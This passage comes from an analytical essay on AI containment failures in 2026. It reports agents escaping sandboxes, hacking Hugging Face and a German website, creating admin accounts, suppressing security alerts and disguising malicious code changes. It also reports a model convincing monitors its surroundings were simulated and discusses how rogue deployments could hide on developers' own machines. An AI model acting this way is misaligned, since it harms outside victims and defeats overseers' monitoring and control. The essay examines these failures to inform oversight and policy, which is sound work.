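new copies. If *R* is below 1 the population dies out, and if it is above 1 the population tends to grow. At the 6 percent rate from the third Palisade target, a copy would have to attack at least 17 machines before its removal. At 33 percent it would need only four. The tests give estimates of *p* on easy targets, but nobody has measured *k* against defenders who are trying to keep it low. It depends on how quickly they respond and on how many poorly protected machines with AI chips the copies can find.

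Developers now have less reason to run such tests themselves. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic in 2026 dropped autonomous replication from the abilities that trigger its ASL-3 safeguards, and OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer delays releases.

### Money

A model that rents its computers legally has to earn money or persuade someone to pay. Evidence from the first half of 2026 suggests models were bad at this. 80,000 Hours describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much money as it could. In four runs it made nothing. In the illustration above, $5,000 would keep a trillion-parameter model running for about five days. Another AI, which the company Andon Labs put in charge of a San Francisco shop, ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom, then listed them for sale. Its scheduling mistakes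 also closed the shop for three days.

Claude Mythos 5 could not raise the money for a phone number when it published its malicious package, so it used a free email service instead. Claude Opus 4.6 had a task that required it to use GPT-3.5 through an account that had run out of credit, so it searched online for someone offering a free model and used that. Agents seem much better at finding free or stolen resources than at earning money, so payment is a weaker barrier than the failed businesses suggest. However, the owner of stolen computing power may notice a slow server or an unexpected bill.

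### Are frontier models too big to hide?

A frontier model is so large that it needs a group of expensive chips with fast connections between them, and few owners leave such machines idle and unwatched. If the model rented chips from a cloud company, it would leave billing records, and the company could cut it off. It could run on cheaper machines by moving parts of itself in and out of memory, but it might then be too slow to do much. The copies in the Palisade tests avoided these problems only because they were small open-weight models that anyone could already download.

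One reply is that small models are catching up. Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on one 80-gigabyte chip, matched GPT-5.4's rate in May 2026, while GPT-5, released nine months earlier, had never succeeded. But a worm built on public weights could spread across the internet without any developer losing control of a private model. Compression is a more relevant worry for an escaped frontier model because it also reduces the memory needed to run the model, though it usually makes the model somewhat less capable.

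A criminal group or government that wanted the model could also supply the chips and money it needs to run, so the model would only have to get its weights to them. The model's inability to run a business would then no longer be a safeguard, and the escape would amount to a theft that the model helped carry out.

I think the strongest reply is that a rogue model could run on its developer's own machines. Frontier developers already have the chips, the network and the weights in one place, and they run huge numbers of legitimate copies among which another could hide. A model's size makes it difficult to run on hijacked servers, but is no obstacle on machines built to run it.

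### METR's study of four companies

The best evidence on that possibility comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. They also shared private information about how staff used AI and how the companies monitored it. METR asked whether agents inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment.

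It concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that agents could not hide a deployment of significant size from an active investigation, or keep it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. 80,000 Hours estimates that an initial foothold would likely be about one copy of a frontier model.

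METR had in mind an agent that takes extra computing resources to help it finish a hard task. Agents given such tasks often cheated or overstepped their limits to finish them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power. An agent that takes over a few machines to finish its work may not be trying to keep running afterwards, so it would probably put less effort into hiding than one that was.

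The agents could complete some software projects that take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check, but they were much weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. An agent can try a piece of code a hundred times and keep the version that works, but it can't do this when hiding from investigators, because the first bad attempt may give it away. Over several weeks, it would have to keep its logins working, communicate with other copies and leave consistent network, billing and activity records.

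A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitoring and found serious weaknesses. The researcher still estimated that a rogue model doing anything substantial would be caught within days, or at most weeks.

METR acknowledges that any company could have withdrawn from its study without the public being told, and that companies could remove private information from the published version. It also says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies, but it stands by the findings. These compromises would tend to make the companies look better, so they give little reason to doubt that small rogue deployments were plausible, but more reason to doubt the reassuring half of the conclusion.

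The July incident, two months later, partly supports both halves. OpenAI's agents created administrator accounts and other footholds on the company's systems. Once responders understood the problem, they removed 22 such accounts and shut down six groups of programs that agents had started, all within the first hours of July 20. But OpenAI found little evidence that the agents had tried to deceive human reviewers, as opposed to automated graders, so a model that was trying to hide from people could have been much harder to remove.

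### Low risk because of limited ability

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers harm from misaligned models more broadly, including harm the company could not reverse. One of its main claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful things without being noticed. Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

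In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

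The review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they judged Anthropic's argument more than they checked its systems. Anthropic had the right to block publication, though it removed nothing.

Limited ability is a good reason to think that a particular model is safe. In one respect it is a better reason than good behaviour, because a model that only pretends to behave well still can't do what is beyond its ability. But it protects only against that model. Developers are working to improve planning, judgement and persistence over long tasks, and the same skills would help an agent keep a hidden deployment running, so the risk can rise even if no safeguard fails. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months of its May report, and Cotra, who helped lead that study, made a similar forecast after the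 July attack.

It is also becoming harder to show that a model lacks an ability. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, but based this judgement partly on past trends and information from Anthropic. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. A model can also deliberately do badly on a test, so a low score is less reassuring if the model might have a reason to hide what it can do.

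In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much more private data than the October review, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low. But METR thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. If models speed up the research that produces their successors, limited ability provides protection for less time. Anthropic lists as a limitation that relevant abilities could change suddenly as models grow. Its August report covered six months of models, and such a jump could happen well within the six months before the next report.

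## How often failures go unnoticed or unreported

The public learns that an AI system has left its developer's control only if somebody notices, understands what happened and says so. A developer may notice nothing, notice something odd but wrongly dismiss it, or know what happened and keep quiet. Better monitoring helps developers notice releases, but does little about poor judgement or secrecy.

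### OpenAI's missed warnings

One of OpenAI's teams saw agents going online without permission and an agent using the improvised message board almost eight weeks before the company realised that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. This was around May 26, when agents first used the package server to reach the internet. OpenAI doesn't explain in its technical report what the team did in response.

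On June 27 a security tool raised an alarm because something inside the research network was scanning other machines for ways in. The staff on call correctly worked out that agents in a hacking test were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other machines. They advised that there was no need to stop the test.

The agents carried on for another week, until their traffic brought the server down. Staff who investigated on July 5 found an unauthorised account and plug-ins that let agents run commands on the server. They rebuilt the server, reported the flaw to its maker and allowed hacking tests to resume on July 7. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board, although the on-call staff had identified it eight days before the investigation.

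Agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on July 11. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut the agents out and announced the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. It had also contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. On July 17 OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data.

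OpenAI was next alerted on July 19, when agents were breaking into its own cloud systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. On July 20, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials and that its own investigation had found the name of OpenAI's package server. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents to the attack. It might have taken longer if the agents had not targeted OpenAI's systems too, although Hugging Face already had a clue pointing to OpenAI.

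The monitoring had raised an alarm two weeks before the attack, so the more serious failure was in judgement. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring software, which reads agents' written reasoning, to cover training runs and tests. Before the attack, it used the software mainly on agents that help its staff write code. The company believes the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about their plans, but OpenAI made the claim in hindsight, when it knew what to look for.

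A new rule about alerts may matter more. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The June 27 alert was real and the staff on call knew it, so under this rule they would have been expected to pause the test.

Neither change helps if agents can interfere with the monitoring. Axios reports that on July 19 agents were able to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

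### Anthropic's searches

Anthropic found out about its own incidents only by looking for them. On July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, it began searching the records of 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have had internet access. By the next day it had found three incidents, involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. The earliest was from April. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the tests, had known the machines were online.

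Anthropic reached two of the three victim organisations, and they had not detected the activity either. PyPI's automatic defences removed Claude's malicious package after about an hour, which stopped the harm from spreading, but Anthropic learned of the package only from its own search.

In that search, Anthropic relied on AI agents to find the relevant records, and they missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while collecting records for METR's outside investigation, and the runs included a fourth incident, from January.

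Anthropic's later search of about 481 million records, in which Claude reviewed those that showed signs of internet access, found all four known incidents again and nothing else as severe. This is some evidence that the search works, but four cases are a small test. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6 percent of the time:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625

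The test was also fairly easy, because Anthropic knew about the four incidents when it designed the search. An agent that misbehaved entirely inside the company's network might have left no sign of internet access, in which case Claude would not have reviewed its records.

A reviewing model can also miss a failure by accepting the explanation of the model it reviews. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated. The company's separate system for blocking dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour.

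METR also searched the many tests it runs on frontier models. In August, METR (2026) reported that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

The delays in the best-documented cases ranged from days to more than a year and a half.

| Failure | When it began | When the developer recognised it | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google engineer copies confidential files | May 2022 | December 2023 | Later uploads, and the engineer's appearance before investors |
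| Unfinished Claude Opus 4.6 attacks outsiders | January 2026 | August 2026 | Collecting records for METR |
| Earliest incident in Anthropic's first search | April 2026 | July 24, 2026 | A search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | July 11, 2026 | July 20, 2026 | An alarm about OpenAI's own systems |

No developer in these cases recognised the failure from an alarm about the original act. The cases include only failures that somebody eventually found, so the typical delay could be longer.

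### Incidents that developers kept quiet

OpenAI has not always told the public what it knew. On September 4, 2026, Reuters reported that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German website in the spring and used it as a bulletin board. OpenAI officials had known for weeks, according to *Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter). The company confirmed the incident only after the Reuters report, according to *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026).

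In a lawsuit filed in November, California alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If that is right, the public heard about roughly a third of them at most. The undisclosed incidents may have been minor, since an agent that briefly reaches a forbidden web page could count as being out of control. But the total also leaves out any incidents that OpenAI failed to notice.

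OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single the company out for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published. OpenAI has disclosed more about its failures than most developers have. One day before it announced its role in the Hugging Face attack, it reported that another unreleased model had escaped a sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

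However, OpenAI could hardly have hidden the Hugging Face attack, because the victim had already announced it and could link it to OpenAI's server. Anthropic's July disclosure is better evidence of openness, because the organisations it had reached didn't know about the intrusions, and Anthropic published an account within a week of finding them.

In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing. In July, KQED noted that Google DeepMind, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developers had reported nothing similar. They may have had no such incidents, failed to find them, or chosen not to report them.

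METR had already found that misbehaviour was common across the industry. According to The Decoder, METR's May report on four companies documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. These included faked results as well as sandbox escapes, so the total does not show how many agents escaped.

The lawsuit could lead developers to disclose either less or more. California cites OpenAI's own publications against it, which may lead other companies to publish less. But the state also treats misleading the public about safety as part of the offence, so withholding information has become riskier too.

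### What the law requires developers to report

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to notify the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering a "critical safety incident". The deadline is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the National Law Review. The law firm O'Melveny writes that large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

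The law's narrow definition of a critical safety incident mentions unauthorised access, but an incident generally counts only if it kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm. If a thief copied a frontier model's weights and no such harm followed, the developer would apparently not have to tell the state. The law also covers dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model, but not during safety tests, where the best-documented containment failures of 2026 happened.

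Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, said at a hearing on August 10 that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. The law did not cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta or the German website either. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

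Outsiders can't easily check because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. Officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but must first consider the risk to trade secrets and security, according to the text of the law published by Counsel Stack. CalMatters (2025) reported that the Office of Emergency Services will start publishing a report on these incidents in 2027. Until then, the public has no official count of the incidents developers have reported.

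Other parts of SB 53 may help uncover more failures. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of how they assess catastrophic risk from using their models internally, and members of the public can report incidents through the Cal OES website. The law also forbids companies to punish employees who report safety risks. An employee who had seen the message board in May could have been a useful source, although the state would not have had to publish what it learned.

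New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours but takes effect only on January 1, 2027. The European Union's Code of Practice comes closest to covering a theft that hurts nobody. Developers that sign it agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the exfiltration of weights by a person or by the model itself, within five days of learning of them. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. The reports go to regulators, so the public might not hear about a theft even if the developer followed the code.

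All these deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident. Anthropic did not know about its January incident until August, so none of them would have required a report before then.

### What outside investigators could examine

OpenAI limited what METR and Redwood Research could investigate after the Hugging Face attack. The period it set, June 26 to July 13, left out the warning signs in May and the break-in at OpenAI itself on July 19. The investigators agreed to answer seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. According to Wijk and colleagues, the scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of the company's own investigation.

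As a result, no outsider has published an independent account of why staff let the test continue on June 27, although that date falls within the period. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI told Mission Local that what OpenAI knew and when remains an open question. California's lawsuit could eventually reveal this, because a court can order a company to hand over internal messages.

The investigators had good but limited access. They read unredacted records of about 1,300 agents and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and gave them about 285 records, then invited them back twice and supplied many more after they pointed out gaps. They could not run the internal model behind about 95 percent of the activity, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could no longer use it either.

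The evidence had weaknesses. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, after agents had gained administrator rights over the cluster that ran it. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages but could not rule it out. One attacking agent gave a malicious code change a harmless-looking description, and the AI that summarised the records for the researchers did not make clear that this was deceptive.

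OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except its general scope and terms. The investigators said that, except where they noted it, the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged that wanting developers to keep inviting outsiders in had influenced some of their drafting choices.

According to The Decoder, METR wants broader investigations of serious incidents, in which investigators can run every model involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Such an investigation could take weeks or months. METR and Redwood had six days on site at OpenAI, and the scope of their investigation excluded how training had produced the behaviour.

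Anthropic agreed to wider terms for METR's investigation of its four incidents. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. METR can read records from outside the periods when the incidents happened, and employees may share confidential information with it. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026, so the detailed accounts of these incidents still come from Anthropic.

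Abdullahi (2026) writes in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that in October Anthropic gave METR's researchers the same access to its internal systems as employees. This was far more access than Jurkovic and colleagues had for their review, when they worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report.

Investigators can gain more access without the public getting more information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Although that is a different subject, the assessment is a good test of how openly METR could report on sensitive material. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had removed material, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did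 this to avoid helping other developers. METR may now be better placed to discover a hidden failure at Anthropic, but readers still have to take much of its reasoning on trust.

### Reading the silence about stolen weights

The absence of any publicly confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights by outsiders is reassuring only if a theft would probably have become public. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 100 developers has a 20 percent chance of suffering a theft, and that 40 percent of thefts become public. On average, 20 developers lose a model, and the public hears about eight of them. That leaves 92 developers with no known theft, and 12 of these have in fact lost a model:

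12 ÷ 92 = 13 percent

Silence has lowered the estimate for any one of them from 20 percent to 13 percent. If 90 percent of thefts became public, only two of the 20 would stay hidden, among 82 developers with no known theft:

2 ÷ 82 = 2.4 percent

In general, if *p* is the chance of a theft before taking the silence into account and *d* is the chance that a theft would become public, the chance that a silent developer has suffered one is

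*p*(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *pd*)

A theft can stay hidden at several points, which makes a high value of *d* hard to reach. If a developer notices 70 percent of thefts, correctly identifies 80 percent of those and discloses 70 percent of the ones it identifies, only 39 percent become public. Victims, journalists and former employees can raise that figure by revealing others, as Reuters did with the German website. A theft from last month has also had less time to become public than one from 2023.

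The kind of thief makes an even bigger difference. Suppose the 20 percent consists of a 5 percent chance of theft by someone who wants to post the model online and a 15 percent chance of theft by spies. If 95 percent of thefts of the first kind but only 20 percent of the second become public, silence again lowers the total to about 13 percent, but spies now account for about 98 percent of it. The chance of a theft by someone who would publish the weights has fallen almost to zero, while the chance of a theft by spies has fallen only from 15 to 13 percent.

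Past containment failures are a reason not to choose a high value of *d*. In mid-July 2026 the public did not know about the break-ins by Claude models in January and April, or about the agents on the German website. Anyone who had taken the lack of public reports as evidence that agents were not attacking outside systems would have been wrong.

Theft by a skilled spy may be even harder to discover. Anthropic could look back to January because it had kept records of what its agents did and wrote, whereas a human intruder leaves no written reasoning and may delete the logs. Developers have a strong commercial reason to look for a thief, and a large transfer of data may leave traces on equipment that the thief doesn't control. Still, 40 percent seems a more defensible guess than 90 percent for the chance of discovering a theft by a capable state, and even 40 percent may be too high.

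## Whether commercial incentives and caution are enough

Developers have their own reasons to keep their models under control, and some people think those reasons are enough. They argue that a model's weights are its developer's most valuable asset, so the developer will pay to protect them, and that the protection money can buy will stop almost anyone who tries to take them. They also argue that developers notice and correct their mistakes before something worse happens.

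The strongest version of the argument that commercial incentives and caution are enough relies on developers' self-interest rather than their concern for the public. A company that loses its best model may lose its lead to a competitor, and a company whose agents attack outsiders alarms its customers and investors. The leading developers also have a lot of money, skilled security staff and the best models for finding flaws in their own software. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor defend a related view of AI products in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect businesses to want AI they can control, because poorly controlled systems make too many expensive mistakes, and they cite self-driving cars as an industry where safety and commercial success have gone together.

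However, self-driving car crashes are public, whereas a customer choosing between two chatbots can't see how many employees are able to copy each model's weights. The market therefore rewards protecting weights much less than it rewards safe driving.

### What a theft costs the developer

A developer's security budget depends on how much it would lose if somebody copied its weights, even though the weights may well be its most valuable asset. After a theft, the developer still has its own copy, along with its customers, staff and chips. A rival that sold cheap access to the stolen model could cost it a great deal, but an intelligence service that used the model to break into foreign power companies might cost it nothing, and the developer might never find out. The loss also shrinks as the model ages. Mistral could joke about the 2024 leak of its model partly because the model was already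 old.

When an agent breaks out of a test, the developer may bear even less of the harm. OpenAI still had its weights after the July attack, while Hugging Face had to investigate the intrusion and replace its credentials. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing resources to help build cyber defences. That figure is not an estimate of the damage, but Hugging Face would not have needed to ask if OpenAI automatically paid for the harm its agents did.

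Economists call a cost that falls on other people an externality. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), a White House report, concluded that externalities may make it rational for companies to spend less on security than is best for society.

### How much security a company would buy

The standard way to work out a security budget is a model that the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published in 2002. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) restates it. Let *p* be the chance of an attack, *v* the chance that an attack succeeds against existing defences, and *ℓ* the loss if it does. Without further spending, the expected loss is *v* × *p* × *ℓ*. If the company spends a further amount *z*, the chance that an attack succeeds falls from *v* to *S*(*z*), and the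 company gains

(*v* − *S*(*z*)) × *p* × *ℓ* − *z*

A company should keep spending on security until an extra dollar prevents only one dollar of expected loss, because any further spending costs it more than it saves. Gordon and Loeb studied two families of functions relating security spending to the probability of a breach. For both, the best budget is never more than about 37 percent of the loss the company would expect without that spending.

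Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a developer has a 10 percent chance per year of losing its weights, and that spending *z* million dollars a year lowers this to

0.10 ÷ (1 + *z*/100)

If the theft would cost the developer $10 billion, or 10,000 million, its total yearly cost in millions is

*z* + 10,000 × 0.10 ÷ (1 + *z*/100)

This is lowest when (1 + *z*/100)² = 10, which gives a budget of about $216 million and leaves a 3.2 percent chance of theft. Suppose instead that the theft would do $50 billion of harm in total, including the developer's own $10 billion. The same calculation gives (1 + *z*/100)² = 50, so the best budget for society is about $607 million, which leaves a 1.4 percent chance of theft.

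Moving from the smaller budget to the larger one costs the developer $391 million a year. It prevents about $874 million of expected harm, but the developer would have borne only $175 million of that. A manager who turns down the extra spending may understand the risk and still be doing what is best for shareholders.

Even a company that counted all the harm would accept some risk. On this invented curve, cutting the yearly chance of theft to 0.1 percent would cost $9.9 billion a year, which is worth paying only if a theft would do at least $10 trillion of harm. A different curve would give different figures, but the last part of the risk is usually the most expensive to remove.

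Gordon and Loeb treat the chance of an attack as fixed, which is a poor assumption when the thief is a government choosing its targets. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who also weighs costs against benefits. With this change, the spending Gordon and Loeb recommend is too low over broad ranges of initial vulnerability, and a rational defender may spend as much as the whole potential loss. The best budget can also jump between nothing and a very large amount, because moderate spending may not be enough to deter the attacker.

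Something similar may be true of model weights. A developer could double its security budget and still be just as exposed to a state's best hackers. RAND judged that SL5, the security level meant to stop them, was out of reach in 2024. If that was right, no budget could then have bought adequate protection, and a developer had to rely on no such state making its model a top priority.

### What a race does to the choice

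Security also slows researchers down. They have to wait for approvals, work on restricted machines and rebuild tools that a new rule has broken. The delay is a nuisance for any company, but one with close rivals may also lose its lead.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how competition could reduce safety across the industry. One company cuts its safety testing to release a product sooner, and the others do the same to keep up. They all end up with less safety than they would have preferred and roughly the same positions in the race.

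In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman turned this idea into a mathematical model in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

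A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind losing, and at *e* = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that they all choose the same *s*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely, which costs *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

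*s* = *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*)

If the formula gives a safety level of 1 or more, every team takes full precautions. With *μ* (the importance of skill) and *e* (enmity) both set to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Five teams choose 0.2, which raises the chance to 80 percent. Halving the enmity between the five teams lowers it to 60 percent. If *μ* is 5, differences in skill matter so much that even five hostile teams gain nothing by taking fewer precautions.

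If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader sets its safety level to its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to full safety. A team that is barely ahead therefore takes almost no precautions. With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, knowing each other's capabilities raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 67 percent for two teams, and from 80 to 83 percent for five. AI developers know a fair amount about each other's progress, because they publish test scores and release models that rivals can try.

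These percentages are not forecasts. The model is too pessimistic in assuming a single prize and a single winner, since real developers release many generations of products and can lose customers who remember an accident. It also assumes that a disaster is as bad for the team that causes it as for everyone else, which is too optimistic. If a company's agents hack an outsider, the company may suffer much less than the victim, which makes cutting corners more tempting.

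*To regulate or not* (2019) models a race with many rounds. Safe players take precautions that reduce their payoff in each round, and they move at normal speed. Unsafe players skip precautions and move faster. Only unsafe players risk a disaster, in proportion to how often they skip precautions. The model is a reasonable description of a company that might lose its own trade secrets, but a poor one of a containment failure that harms other people.

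Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. Pairs of participants chose between Safe and Unsafe development for at least five rounds, after which each extra round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Choosing Unsafe moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and gave a higher immediate payoff. Each Unsafe choice also increased the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

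The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, but found no significant difference between the 60 and 90 percent groups. Participants' general willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices either. In a further analysis of 338 participants, which the researchers had not planned in advance, people were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. In the full statistical models, the odds were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high.

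The finding about falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. After rounds in which both players chose Safe, players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two full models. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that those who were ahead chose it slightly more often. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people copy a rival's risk-taking than that they take more risks when they are behind. The participants were also playing for small stakes, and a company's board might behave differently.

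Governments can be in the same position. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if they thought the alternative was falling behind a rival. But a government that sees AI as a matter of national security also has a reason to help protect the weights, and can offer companies intelligence and skills they lack.

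### When security helps a company stay ahead

Theft can wipe out a leader's lead overnight, which is an important reason to invest in security that the race models leave out. Suppose a developer is three months ahead of a rival that would otherwise progress at the same speed. Strict security would slow the developer down by 10 percent, so it would lose 1.2 months of its lead every year and the rival would catch up after two and a half years. Without strict security, the rival has a 10 percent chance per year of stealing the model and catching up, so the expected loss is only 0.3 months per year. If the company cares only about staying ahead, it will still choose weaker security.

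With a lead of 12 months, the expected loss from theft is also 1.2 months per year, so the two options lose the developer the same amount of time. A developer with a longer lead should choose strict security. Armstrong and colleagues likewise found that a leader takes more precautions when it is further ahead. Close competition can therefore weaken security even when every company is worried about theft.

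These figures depend heavily on how much security slows research, and there is no good public estimate of how much SL5 would cost or how much it would slow developers down. The slowdown could be large, because researchers who now start an experiment in minutes might have to book time in a secure room if networks were isolated and access supervised. If this slowed a developer by 25 percent, a three-month lead would last only a year.

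Preventing containment failures has no similar benefit. A rival doesn't usually gain anything when a developer's agent breaks into an unrelated company, so protecting its lead gives the developer no extra reason to build a better sandbox. Its reasons are its reputation, the law, the danger to its own systems and whatever concern its staff have for other people.

### What developers did after the incidents

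Those reasons had a considerable effect in 2026. After the July incident, OpenAI stopped the tests, locked down the weights, and paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. It also moved staff to security and safety work. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold, and the company reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI was then preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Investors may dislike delays, but they also dislike the risk that a company's software will hack other firms.

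OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. This is stronger evidence of caution than the July pause, because nobody outside OpenAI had forced the decision by announcing an attack. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the delay to its product line was fairly short.

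Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a security drive that began in early April, three months before the Hugging Face attack. The company had decided that Claude Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. It gave security priority over other work, including research where necessary, and paused most new product features. Its clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default, and fewer people and programs have standing access to the systems that hold weights.

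As the reassuring argument predicts, Anthropic noticed that its asset had become more valuable and spent more on protecting it, without waiting for a theft. But the drive concentrated on Anthropic's own systems and missed tests that other organisations ran, where its models were getting onto the internet. In those tests, Anthropic had largely relied on one layer of defence, the set-up of the test environment.

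After finding its incidents, the company paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, more briefly, its own tests. It also paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. It built software that blocks an agent's attempt to escape before the command runs. Before the real test begins, outside testers now have to check that the task is solvable and get the model to try to break out of the sandbox under close supervision. They also have to phrase limits as orders ("You should not access the internet") rather than as statements of fact, which may turn out to be false. These changes address the causes of the incidents, so they should prevent many similar ones.

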